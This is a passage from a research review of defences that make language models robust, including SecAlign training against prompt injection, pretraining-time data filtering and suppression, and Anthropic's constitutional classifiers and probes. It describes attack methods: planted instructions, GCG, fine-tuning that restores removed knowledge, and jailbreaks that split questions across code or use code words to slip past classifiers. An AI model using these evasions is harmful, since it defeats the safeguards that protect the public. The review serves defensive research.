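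This rule makes training data easy to produce. Suppose one example in a public dataset asks for a summary of a hotel review, and another asks for the capital of Peru. A program pastes the second question onto the end of the review. The good answer is the summary, and the bad answer is "Lima". Both answers are already in the dataset, so nobody has to label anything. In 10% of cases, the program also inserts a fake answer before the planted question, so that it looks as if the model has finished the user's task and received a new one.

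SecAlign then uses direct preference optimization, with the loss

L = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y_good | x) / π₀(y_good | x)) − log(π(y_bad | x) / π₀(y_bad | x)) ] )

Here x is the input with the planted question, π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and π₀ is the same probability in the original model. Each fraction measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, usually 0.1, sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference between the two answers. At the start both fractions are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the good answer's fraction rises relative to the bad answer's.

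An earlier Berkeley method, StruQ, trained only on the good answer. That makes one good answer more likely, but an answer to the planted question can remain likely too, because a language model has an enormous number of possible outputs. SecAlign also includes the bad answer in training, which made attacks much less successful. The test planted an order to print a particular word and counted an attack as successful if the answer began with that word. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the strongest automated attack succeeded 97% of the time without a defence, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the figures were 89%, 27% and 1%. Hand-written attacks stopped working altogether in this test.

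Training Llama-7B took about two hours on four A100s, the hardware available to the typical academic in the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues. The quality of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, barely changed. MMLU scores fell by 2 to 3 points on two models that Chen and colleagues had instruction-tuned themselves. They concluded that SecAlign models were about as useful as undefended ones, which would have satisfied the third premise.

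A larger test by some of the same researchers contradicted that conclusion. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied SecAlign to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The share of tasks the model completed on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. Li and Zhao saw a similar problem in small models.

The cause was the training data, in which SecAlign had always put the planted instruction at the end, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. Most of the original tests didn't reveal the mistake because they contained only one genuine instruction, followed by a document. But an agent often gets a long list of rules from its developer and then the user's request, and the model ignored that request. In one example, the user asked the model to read a file of notices from a landlord and adjust the rent payment, and the model returned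 an empty answer.

### How Meta-SecAlign repaired the recipe

Meta-SecAlign changes the training data but keeps the same loss. One change is to put about half of the planted instructions at the beginning of the document and the rest at the end, so that the model can't rely on position and has to learn which part of the input comes from an untrusted source.

Second, the model being trained writes the answers. The original model's response to the user's task without the planted instruction serves as the good answer, and its response to the planted instruction alone serves as the bad one. The old answers came from a much weaker OpenAI model, so SecAlign had also been training its models to imitate that model's style. The model completed 84.5% of AgentDojo tasks with both changes, but only 15.5% with either one alone.

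Fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's answers protected it less than fine-tuning it on its own. On SEP, a test with thousands of different injected tasks, planted instructions still worked 36.2% of the time after training on GPT-5's answers, but only 4.0% after training on the model's own. Chen and colleagues think that some of the training on another model's answers goes into changing the model's style. This is good evidence for the first premise, because the best training answers came from the undefended model itself. It could already do both the user's task and the injected one, and training only had to teach it which to do.

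The table compares the versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The first three rows measure usefulness without an attack, and the others measure attack success.

| Measure | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| WASP web-browsing tasks completed | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 50.0% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
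| Attack success on SEP | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |
| Attack success on AgentDojo | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Attack success with GCG | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

SecAlign's perfect score against attacks on AgentDojo is weak evidence of robustness, because the model completes only 6% of its tasks and so will rarely carry out an attacker's task either. Meta-SecAlign's large gain in completed AgentDojo tasks is also misleading. The undefended Llama-3.3-70B often failed to produce a usable tool call or got stuck repeating one, and the training happened to fix both problems. Other models' task completion rates fell by one or two percentage points after the same training.

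The recipe has also worked on newer models, and in the paper's tests its benefit did not shrink as the models got better. A 2026 revision of the paper includes Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from April 2026 that scores far higher than Llama-3.3-70B on most of the same benchmarks. After fine-tuning, attack success fell from 26.7% to 2.2% on AgentDojo and from 98.9% to 6.4% on SEP. The share of AgentDojo tasks the model completed fell from 89.7% to 87.6%, and its GPQA Diamond score fell from 81.3% to 79.3%. The team also trained Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 109 billion parameters, and got broadly similar results.

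Some of the results compare well with closed models from 2025. On SEP, planted instructions worked 52.6% of the time against GPT-5 and 74.6% against Gemini 3 Pro, but 4.0% against the defended 70-billion-parameter Llama. On agent tasks, which developers of closed models presumably care about more, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as Meta-SecAlign. Chen and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't like for like, because the closed models have unknown defences.

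The defence made the model better at paraphrasing commands. The team tested this because a model that ignores instructions in documents might also struggle with documents that legitimately contain them, such as a manual that a user wants rewritten. The undefended Llama correctly rewrote 19.8% of the commands and often carried out the command instead, while the defended model correctly rewrote 78.9%.

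### How academic the work was

Universities contributed to all three lines of work, but only latent adversarial training looks much like the independent academic project this argument is about. Most of its main contributors were in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and several were also at universities, including Georgia Tech, Maryland, Bristol and University College London. Casper and his co-supervisor were at MIT. One author worked at Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, provided some of the money, and the non-profit Center for AI Safety provided the computing.

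Nine of the circuit-breaking paper's ten authors listed Gray Swan AI, a security company, as an affiliation, and three also listed Carnegie Mellon University. Zico Kolter, who helped develop circuit breaking, has held both academic and industry roles. He heads Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department, was Gray Swan's chief technical adviser, and chaired the safety and security committee of OpenAI's board. In *Building Safe and Robust AI Systems*, an invited talk at the ICLR machine-learning conference, Kolter (2025) named resistance to jailbreaks as an area of progress. Dan Hendrycks, the paper's last author, ran the Center for AI Safety and advised Elon Musk's company xAI, according to *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

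Berkeley and Meta worked together on SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign. Four of SecAlign's six authors were at Meta, one was at Berkeley and one was at both. Meta also made the Llama models that the team trained, and a joint Meta-Berkeley programme supported the research.

A university group could repeat any of the training on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters using the four GPUs that many academics already have. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, so one eight-GPU machine should have enough memory to train it with LoRA. Better-equipped groups could do this. But Meta-SecAlign also required dozens of evaluations on large models, and it reports that limited computing power prevented tests of more settings, even with Meta's involvement.

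The companies' earlier training may have helped too. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend starting from a company's instruction-tuned model, and suspect that the rich data used to train such a model makes it easier to secure. Their results support this only weakly. SecAlign reduced the strongest attack's success rate to 8% on Meta's instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B and to 9% on a version the team had instruction-tuned from the base model with public data.

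### Limits the authors state

None of these methods covers every kind of misuse. Circuit breaking applies to content that a model should never produce, so it can't help when an answer is harmful only in context, or when an attacker just wants the model to make a mistake, such as mislabelling a picture. Zou and colleagues tested it in single-turn conversations. SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign offer no protection against jailbreaks, because they are designed for cases where the user is honest. They also depend on the surrounding software to mark correctly which parts of the input are trusted, so they don't help an agent that has to work this out for itself.

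Attackers who adapt to the defence remain a problem. GCG still succeeded 47.1% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model, which is about half its original rate but far too high for an agent with access to someone's bank account. GCG requires the model's weights, but anyone can download them. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues also point to later attacks that use search and reinforcement learning, and say they have not solved prompt injection. They mention two 2026 methods, SecPO and SecOPD, that aim to resist adaptive attacks better. A third 2026 paper describes an image attack that worked on their defended Qwen3.6-27B.

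The team trained and tested Qwen3.6-27B with its reasoning switched off. They expect that securing a model that reasons before it answers will require reinforcement learning, which is harder and more expensive than preference training on a fixed dataset. Most leading models now reason, so some of this evidence may not apply to them.

The researchers who developed latent adversarial training have tried it only on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and they found it hard to set up. Results depended on the dataset, the layers they attacked and the size of the disturbance, and training could become unstable. The SecAlign paper says it is unknown how its models would behave after further fine-tuning. In separate experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove knowledge from models and found that a little retraining restored much of it.

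Sheshadri and colleagues are also cautious about why their method works. They hoped that attacking the activations would remove the parts of the model responsible for harmful behaviour, since other research suggests that ordinary fine-tuning mostly suppresses them. Their results are consistent with removal, but suppression that is harder to undo would produce similar scores, and they did not examine the trained models' internals to check which had occurred.

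## The case that robustness has to be built in during pretraining

Sheshadri and colleagues couldn't tell whether their training had removed harmful behaviour from a model or only suppressed it. People who want to build in robustness during pretraining expect later training only to suppress it. A model trained on thousands of virology papers has stored much of their content in its weights, and on this view later training mainly changes when the model uses it. Anyone who fine-tunes the model again can recover the knowledge with far less training than the model needed to learn it. It would therefore be better to keep the model from learning it at all, and perhaps from learning bad habits too, such as writing insults or helping with fraud.

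If this is right, a university group that starts from a finished model can't add the most durable kind of protection. But the evidence is stronger for what a model knows than for how it tends to behave, and nearly all of it comes from small models.

### From labelled text to safety pretraining

Korbak, Shi and colleagues made an early version of this case in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), using models with 124 million parameters. They wanted the models to avoid offensive text, personal information such as addresses, and Python code that broke the language's style guide. For each goal, an automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of the training data.

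They compared five ways of using the scores, and conditional training gave the best results overall. It puts a "good" or "bad" label in front of each sentence, depending on its score, and trains the model to predict the labels along with the text. Ordinary pretraining maximises

log P(sentence | earlier text)

and conditional training maximises

log P(label, sentence | earlier text)

After training, the user prompts the model with the "good" label. The model has still learned grammar and facts from the offensive sentences, but it has also learned that they follow the other label. This method, called conditional training, reduced the average toxicity score of the models' text from 0.0141 to 0.0011 with little loss of capability. Leaving out the low-scoring documents also worked well, but on two of the three tasks it reduced capability more than any other method. Korbak and colleagues therefore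 argued for keeping bad text in the data and labelling it.

They also tested adding the labels later, by taking ordinary models that had finished half or nine-tenths of their training and switching to conditional training for the rest. On personal information, where lower scores are better, the model with labels throughout scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for the model with labels in the second half and 0.0023 for the one with labels in the last tenth. An automated attacker needed ten rounds of improving its prompts to make the model with labels throughout do as badly as a fine-tuned one did after a single round.

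This doesn't quite show that early training matters more, because the model with labels throughout was also trained on two to ten times as much labelled text. Korbak and colleagues concluded that good behaviour depends closely on the amount of feedback. In practice, fine-tuning gets much less than a tenth of the training budget, so pretraining would have the advantage whether the benefit comes from starting early or from more feedback.

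Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, extended the idea to a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The whole team was at Carnegie Mellon University and included Andy Zou and Zico Kolter, who had also worked on circuit breaking. The team scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5, then used a language model to add context to pages that scored 1 to 3. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened. The team turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into short educational texts about why such requests are wrong.

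The team also scattered a warning tag through harmful text. At every step of generation, a method called SafeBeam compares several possible continuations and discards the half that are most likely, by the model's predictions, to lead to the tag.

The team then gave every model the same instruction tuning, including examples of refusals, after which they all refused nearly every harmful request. Differences between the models appeared only when the team fine-tuned them on harmless school maths problems and tried the harmful requests again.

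| Pretraining data | Attack success after maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Those pages plus rewritten ones | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Plus warning tags and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

Training only on safe pages made the model's refusals less durable. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. When they added the tags only during instruction tuning, attacks succeeded about 30% of the time, compared with about 8% when the tags were in the pretraining data.

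In a harsher test, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, fine-tuned the finished model on harmful questions with harmful answers. Attack success rose above 75%, or above 60% with SafeBeam. The extra work in pretraining had protected the model's refusals when it was fine-tuned on harmless maths data, but it gave little protection against deliberate attempts to remove them.

### Deep Ignorance

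In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to keep a model from learning biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself, such as how mutations affect the spread of a virus. An existing benchmark, WMDP-Bio, has multiple-choice questions on this material. The team worked at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, and Casper was also the senior author of the work on latent adversarial training.

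Checking hundreds of millions of documents with a language model would take a lot of computation, so the team filtered in two stages. First, they used Llama 3.3 70B to extract technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched the training data for those terms with a simple program. About 92% of pretraining documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further checks. Second, a small classifier selected which of the flagged documents to remove. It was trained on about 198,000 examples, including ordinary biology papers that should stay in the training data. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 H100s.

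The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining data. A milder version used the classifier only for the last stage of training, where the classifier roughly halved the number of documents removed.

The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For the filtered models, it repeated some of the remaining documents so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. The models differed only in their training data, which makes this a much cleaner experiment than anyone can run on a company's finished model.

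Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP-Bio questions right, so O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder test of 1,076 questions, in which the model doesn't see the options and is scored on which answer it assigns the highest probability.

For comparison, they applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, alone and with latent adversarial training. Before any tampering, these defences worked about as well as filtering. Circuit breaking did slightly better when the model could see the answer options, while the filtered models scored no better than chance when they couldn't. Neither approach reduced general knowledge or common-sense reasoning overall.

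The differences appeared under a fine-tuning attack that trained each model on the 24,453 documents twice, a total of about 305 million tokens over roughly 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times as well as the post-training defences. Earlier studies had usually broken such defences within a few hundred steps.

The best support for the argument comes from a second kind of fine-tuning, on Wikipedia articles unrelated to virology. The circuit-broken models quickly began answering the biology questions again, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The articles couldn't have taught the models virology, so the circuit-broken models must still have had the knowledge in their weights.

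Filtering was not effective in every test. When attackers altered the activations directly, the filtered models did surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions, but not when the options were hidden. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack made the models better at guessing.

The fine-tuning attack also takes little compute, about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, and someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data may be harder to get than compute. Creating the WMDP data and questions cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material should be harder to collect. But they don't know how much effort an attacker would need to make a dataset that works, so this defence of the method is still a guess.

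### What filtering cannot stop

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone includes in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and let the models read the relevant abstract before answering. The filtered models did well, because they could read and reason normally even though they hadn't learned the facts. An agent built on a filtered model could use a search tool to look up the missing information.

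Circuit breaking works better here because it disrupts the model's processing of the subject wherever the text comes from. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking did badly on the questions even when given the abstract. The combination also resisted most other attacks at least as well as either method alone. But every defence failed when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

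How much it matters that a model can use supplied information depends on what the information is. A person who can find the right paper with a search engine may not need the model to read it for them. For a closed model, this ability can even be an advantage. A developer could give trusted biologists a version connected to a database of sensitive papers and give everyone else the same model without the database.

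Besides filtering, the team also tried teaching the model false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers with errors and mixed the altered versions into the last stage of training. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The false papers may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

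### DETER: training against the removed text

Filtering can also leave some of the subject in the training data. A document about cell biology may teach a little medicine, and a stricter filter would also remove more of the useful biology. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), from the Swiss technical university EPFL, adds a second defence that uses the removed documents as negative examples.

Ordinary pretraining changes the weights θ to reduce the prediction loss L on the filtered text. Every 50 steps, DETER also takes one step in the other direction, which makes the model worse at predicting medical text. In simplified form:

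ordinary step: θ ← θ − η∇L(filtered text)

suppression step: θ ← θ + cη∇L(medical text)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, η is the learning rate and c sets the strength of suppression. The method is called gradient ascent, and researchers who use it after pretraining often find that it damages the model's other abilities. In DETER, the next 50 ordinary steps can repair this damage. Suppression adds about 2% to the computation.

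Training software keeps running averages of past gradients, and DETER uses separate averages for the two kinds of step. When a 113-million-parameter model shared one set, its loss on medical text went up by 11 instead of 0.5, but nearly all of the difference disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. The loss on biology text also went up by more than 25. How badly a model does at a subject before an attack is therefore a poor guide to how long it will take to relearn that subject.

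Glarou and Jaggi chose medicine because small models can learn enough of it to measure. They removed the most medical 20% of an educational web dataset and used the most medical 5% for suppression. To test resistance, they fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, a medical literature database, and counted how many tokens of fine-tuning it needed to predict unseen PubMed text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The table gives this count in millions for three of their four model sizes.

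| Method | 113M parameters | 521M | 1.03B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering with suppression (DETER) | 0.39 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

The unlearning method, RMU, is applied after pretraining and pushes the model's activations on medical text towards a random direction. At the largest model size, undoing RMU took about 1.5 times as much fine-tuning as undoing filtering alone, while undoing DETER took about 20 times as much. Both methods started from filtered data and used the same amount of medical text, so the comparison suggests that suppression works better during pretraining than afterwards.

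Token filtering, which Neil Rathi and Alec Radford proposed in 2026, hides individual medical words and phrases and leaves the rest of the document in place. According to Glarou and Jaggi, Rathi and Radford found that this removes a subject with less damage to other knowledge and works better as models grow. In the DETER experiments, token filtering was much easier to undo than DETER when measured on PubMed text, but on medical exam questions it had matched DETER by the end of a longer attack.

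DETER barely affected the largest model's predictions of general text. The damage was greater in biology, the nearest subject the model was supposed to keep, but only somewhat greater than the damage from document filtering alone.

The attack needs very little compute in absolute terms. Fine-tuning the largest model on 2.09 million tokens would take about two minutes on one A100 running at a third of its peak speed. Glarou and Jaggi point out that every filtered model reached the unfiltered model's loss during the attack. The growth from 3 times to 20 times as models got larger is promising, but it comes from one subject and one pretraining run per model, and the largest model had only a billion parameters. A developer couldn't rely on that trend continuing in a model hundreds of times larger.

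### Why 300 million tokens and 0.10 million need not conflict

The two studies measured filtering's resistance to fine-tuning differently. O'Brien and colleagues tracked how many biology questions filtered models answered correctly during an attack of 300 million tokens, which filtering withstood. In the other study, filtering failed after 0.10 million tokens, the point at which a filtered model predicted PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model did.

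A model can get much better at predicting medical papers without learning much medicine, because it can pick up the vocabulary, the way authors report statistics, and the usual order of methods and results. At 5,000 tokens per paper, 100,000 tokens is only 20 papers. That could teach a model a good deal about how medical papers are written, but not how to treat most diseases.

The subjects differ too. Medicine is very broad, and the medical filter was designed to leave in related areas such as public health, psychology and pregnancy, so the filtered model had still been trained on a lot of material that helps with medical text. The biology in *Deep Ignorance* is more specialised, and its strict filter tended to remove too much rather than too little.

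The models also had different amounts to learn. The unfiltered DETER model had a billion parameters and was trained on about 20 billion tokens, so matching its modest knowledge of medicine should be fairly easy. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* was nearly seven times larger and was trained on more than 25 times as many tokens. Using both measures on the same models would show how much each of these differences matters.

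### Removing knowledge and instilling conduct

Filtering produced a durable safeguard in O'Brien and colleagues' models, but it made refusals less durable in Maini and colleagues' Carnegie Mellon model. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked the Carnegie Mellon models, the filtered versions were not consistently harder to fine-tune into misbehaving than the unfiltered ones.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference is between knowledge and propensities, meaning tendencies to behave in certain ways. Knowledge of how to modify a particular virus is precise and appears in relatively few documents, so a model that isn't trained on them probably won't learn it. Insulting someone, or trying to help with a harmful request, takes no special knowledge. A model that can write a persuasive letter for a charity can write one for a fraudster, even if its training data contained no fraud. This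 is a hypothesis, but it fits the results from both teams.

The boundary isn't always clear, because a model may work out harmful information from harmless facts. Medicine and biology are full of facts that are useful to know but can be reversed to cause harm. Li and colleagues, at Tsinghua University, studied this with invented drugs and side effects. They allowed statements such as "drug B leads to heart failure", which a patient might need to know, but counted it as harmful to answer a request for a drug that causes heart failure. When they removed every text that went from the harm to the drug, the model still learned to reverse the allowed statements, and attackers who wrote the start of its answer succeeded 31% of the time. Removing all mention of harmful effects stopped nearly all the attacks from working, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%.

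Li and colleagues therefore tried to teach behavior during pretraining instead. Their method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, splits ordinary web text into passages of up to about 100 words and inserts a short verdict after each one. A small classifier labels each passage as safe or by the kind of harm it involves. The text ends after an unsafe verdict, so the model learns to stop there. The instruction-tuning data includes the same kind of verdict, so the finished model checks its own answer as it writes.

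The team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model in this way on 100 billion tokens. It resisted prefilling and GCG attacks better than an ordinary model or the Carnegie Mellon one. To test whether pretraining mattered, they also trained a model that saw the verdicts only after pretraining. It recognised 80% of unsafe answers, compared with 91% for the model that saw the verdicts throughout. Both models withstood harmless fine-tuning, but harmful fine-tuning quickly erased the checking habit in the model that learned it late.

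However, the good results against harmful fine-tuning depend on safeguards that the developer applies during fine-tuning. Li and colleagues mixed about 30 of the original instruction-tuning examples into the attacker's data and made every answer begin with the marker that starts a safety check. Attack success after harmful fine-tuning was 7% with both measures and 79.5% without them. A company that sells fine-tuning can take these measures, but nobody can impose them on people who download a model. For open-weight models, then, the habit was almost as easy to remove as an ordinary refusal, even though it was in the pretraining data from the start.

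The advantage of including the verdicts in pretraining may also shrink as models get larger. Li and colleagues tested models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Those that saw the verdicts only after pretraining improved rapidly with size at recognising unsafe text, though even at 4 billion parameters they hadn't caught up with those that saw them during pretraining. If the trend continues, a frontier model may be able to learn this particular skill well enough from a small dataset, which would favour fine-tuning.

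A related approach changes what models read about AI. Li and colleagues cite 2026 work by Tice and colleagues, who added more positive discussion of well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data. The resulting model took far fewer misaligned actions, meaning ones its developers didn't intend. This is also evidence about how the model behaves, and it doesn't suggest that the model lost any dangerous knowledge.

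None of these pretraining experiments measured prompt injection, where Meta-SecAlign achieved some of the best results for fine-tuning. Filtering seems unlikely to help much, because planted instructions can be harmless in themselves and a useful model has to understand them.

### When to intervene

Most of these methods change the data from the first step of pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), also at Carnegie Mellon, tested whether that is the best time to start. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, using the rewritten pages, refusals and warning tags from *Safety Pretraining*. One model used this data from the start, and two others switched to it after 20% and 60% of training, having trained only on safe pages until then. A fourth trained only on safe pages throughout.

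With ordinary text generation, the models that switched 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining gave the safest answers straight after pretraining, and the one that never switched gave the least safe. After fine-tuning on maths, switching at about 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning worked better. Sam and colleagues think this is because SafeBeam relies on the model strongly associating the tag with harmful text, and more training reinforces that association.

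GCG attacks gave a different result again. With SafeBeam, the models that switched at 20% or 60% resisted these attacks much better, but without it, timing made no noticeable difference. So the study doesn't identify one best time to switch. An earlier start also means more safety data in total, which makes the effect of timing harder to isolate, although more data didn't consistently produce safer models.

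Glarou and Jaggi tested when to start suppressing knowledge during pretraining. In their 521-million-parameter model, starting 60% of the way through made medical knowledge 16 times as hard to relearn as filtering alone did, compared with 13.5 times when suppression ran from the beginning. The later start did more damage to the model's knowledge of biology. In both studies, the method still worked when it started partway through pretraining, and sometimes worked better.

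Some open developers, including the Olmo 3 team, publish partly trained versions of their models. A university group could make these experiments cheaper by starting from one of these and paying only for the rest of the training. This would not exactly repeat either study, because the published version would already have been trained on the text that Sam, Glarou and their colleagues kept out of the early stages.

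### Pretraining experiments that academics can afford

Universities and non-profits did much of this work, and some of it took very little computing power. The table estimates the compute for one training run from each project, using the usual rule (6 × parameters × tokens). The last column assumes four A100s, which is what a typical academic has, running at a third of their peak speed.

| Experiment | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Time on four A100s |
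|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and bad labels | 124 million | 3.3 billion | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | Under 2 hours |
| DETER, largest model | 1.03 billion | 21 billion | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 3.5 days |
| Safety reflection | 1.7 billion | 100 billion | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 4 weeks |
| Timing of interventions | 1.7 billion | 600 billion | 6.1 × 10²¹ | 6 months |
| Deep Ignorance | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 1.7 years |
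| Kimi K2, for comparison | 32 billion active | 15.5 trillion | 3 × 10²⁴ | 230 years |

Glarou and Jaggi trained their largest model on five A100s, which would take about three days at that speed. Many academic groups could repeat the experiment with another subject, a different filter or a stronger attack. The timing study needed several six-month runs on hardware of this scale, and *Deep Ignorance* needed a large cluster. EleutherAI relied partly on GPUs donated by the cloud company CoreWeave, and the team ran its tampering experiments on Britain's Isambard cluster.

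Groups that can't pretrain models can still use the results, because O'Brien and colleagues have published their filtered and unfiltered models. A group with a few GPUs can fine-tune both and compare how the missing knowledge comes back. It can also look for internal differences between models that never learned something and models that learned it but had it suppressed by later training.

Academic labs are still far from being able to pretrain a frontier model. Training Kimi K2 took more than 20,000 times as much computation as the largest DETER run, and results from a billion-parameter model may not hold at that size. A larger model might infer more of what a filter removed, or its capabilities might be easier to suppress selectively, as the DETER results suggest. Academics can measure the trend across small models, but only a developer can check whether it continues at frontier scale.

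A university group that accepts the case for pretraining would therefore aim to give developers a method to use in their next model. Several companies already mention filtering harmful material out of their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked that the filtering had worked. For now, outsiders have to rely mostly on small open experiments like these to learn about the method.

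## The case that the gains that matter depend on frontier developers

An attacker who wants to misuse a commercial model has to get past all of its developer's safeguards. The developer can run a filter on every conversation, see what attackers try, and retrain the filter when something gets through. It can also train the model with far more reinforcement learning than a university could afford. Some researchers think these measures do the most to make deployed models robust. If so, progress depends on private models, records of how people use them, and the infrastructure that serves them to millions of users. Academics would then contribute most by finding failures, measuring them properly, and explaining why they happen.

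### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for one such filter. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a list of rules in plain English, which they call a constitution. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry and forbid helping someone purify restricted chemicals. They then had a model without refusal training write both permitted and forbidden requests and answers. They translated and paraphrased these examples, wrapped them in known jailbreaks, and had a model invent further attacks.

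They fine-tuned two language models on this data to act as filters. One checks the user's request. The other estimates, after each token Claude writes, the probability that the full answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the filter stops the answer. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can change the rules, generate new data and retrain the filters without changing Claude.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly every question in a subject. The attackers spent more than 3,000 hours, by the team's estimate, trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They submitted 113 reports, but none described a strategy that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.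 However, the prototype refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic, which no commercial service could accept.

A more usable version, built to block requests about chemical weapons, increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It reduced the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to under 5%, but the paper doesn't report a human test of it. In January 2026 Anthropic wrote that a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak against the first generation of classifiers, although the 2025 paper reports none.

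Sharma and colleagues also compared the layers of defence on a random sample of prompts from the human test. The prompts worked 16% of the time on a model with no safety training and 14% of the time on one with Anthropic's usual safety training. Adding the request filter reduced this to 2%, and using both filters reduced it to 0.5%. This is good evidence that a filter can add much more protection than a company's usual safety training. It doesn't show that filters beat the best fine-tuning, because they didn't test circuit breaking or latent adversarial training on the same prompts.

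One apparent universal jailbreak came from a mistake in the surrounding software, which let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. A university group testing the filter alone would have missed this.

### The 2026 version

Later attackers found two ways round the filters. Some scattered a forbidden question through computer code and had Claude reassemble it. Others had Claude answer in code words, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless to a filter that hadn't seen the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two filters with one that reads the question and answer together.

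This filter was about 50% more expensive to run, so the team looked for a cheap way to decide which conversations needed it. They ended up using a linear probe on Claude's own activations. For each token t, it computes a score

z_t = w · a_t + b

where a_t is the list of activations from every layer, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The probe averages the score over 16 tokens during training, so that a single odd word doesn't trigger it.

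The training data labels whole conversations, but a harmful answer often begins with a harmless paragraph. Training the probe to call every token in it harmful would teach it the wrong thing. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss at each token by

exp(z̄_t) / Σ exp(z̄_s)

where z̄ is the averaged score and the sum covers every position s in the conversation. The most suspicious tokens get most of the weight. In a harmful conversation, the probe can then pass the innocent opening at little cost. In a harmless one, a confident false alarm carries a heavy penalty.

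In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger filter. The table compares this system with earlier designs. A jailbreak counts as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Design | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
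|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter for both | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then large one | 5 | 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large filter | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Together, the three newer designs had eight high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the first design. The counts are too small to rank the three against each other, and the attackers faced different versions of Claude and different payment rules. The large reduction in computation is much clearer.

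Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final design in about 1,700 hours of attacks. Nobody found one for the third design during its bounty programme either, but experts outside the programme then broke it with a lot of effort and automated tools. The final design may have similar weaknesses that its testers missed.

### What outsiders can reproduce, and the case for open filters

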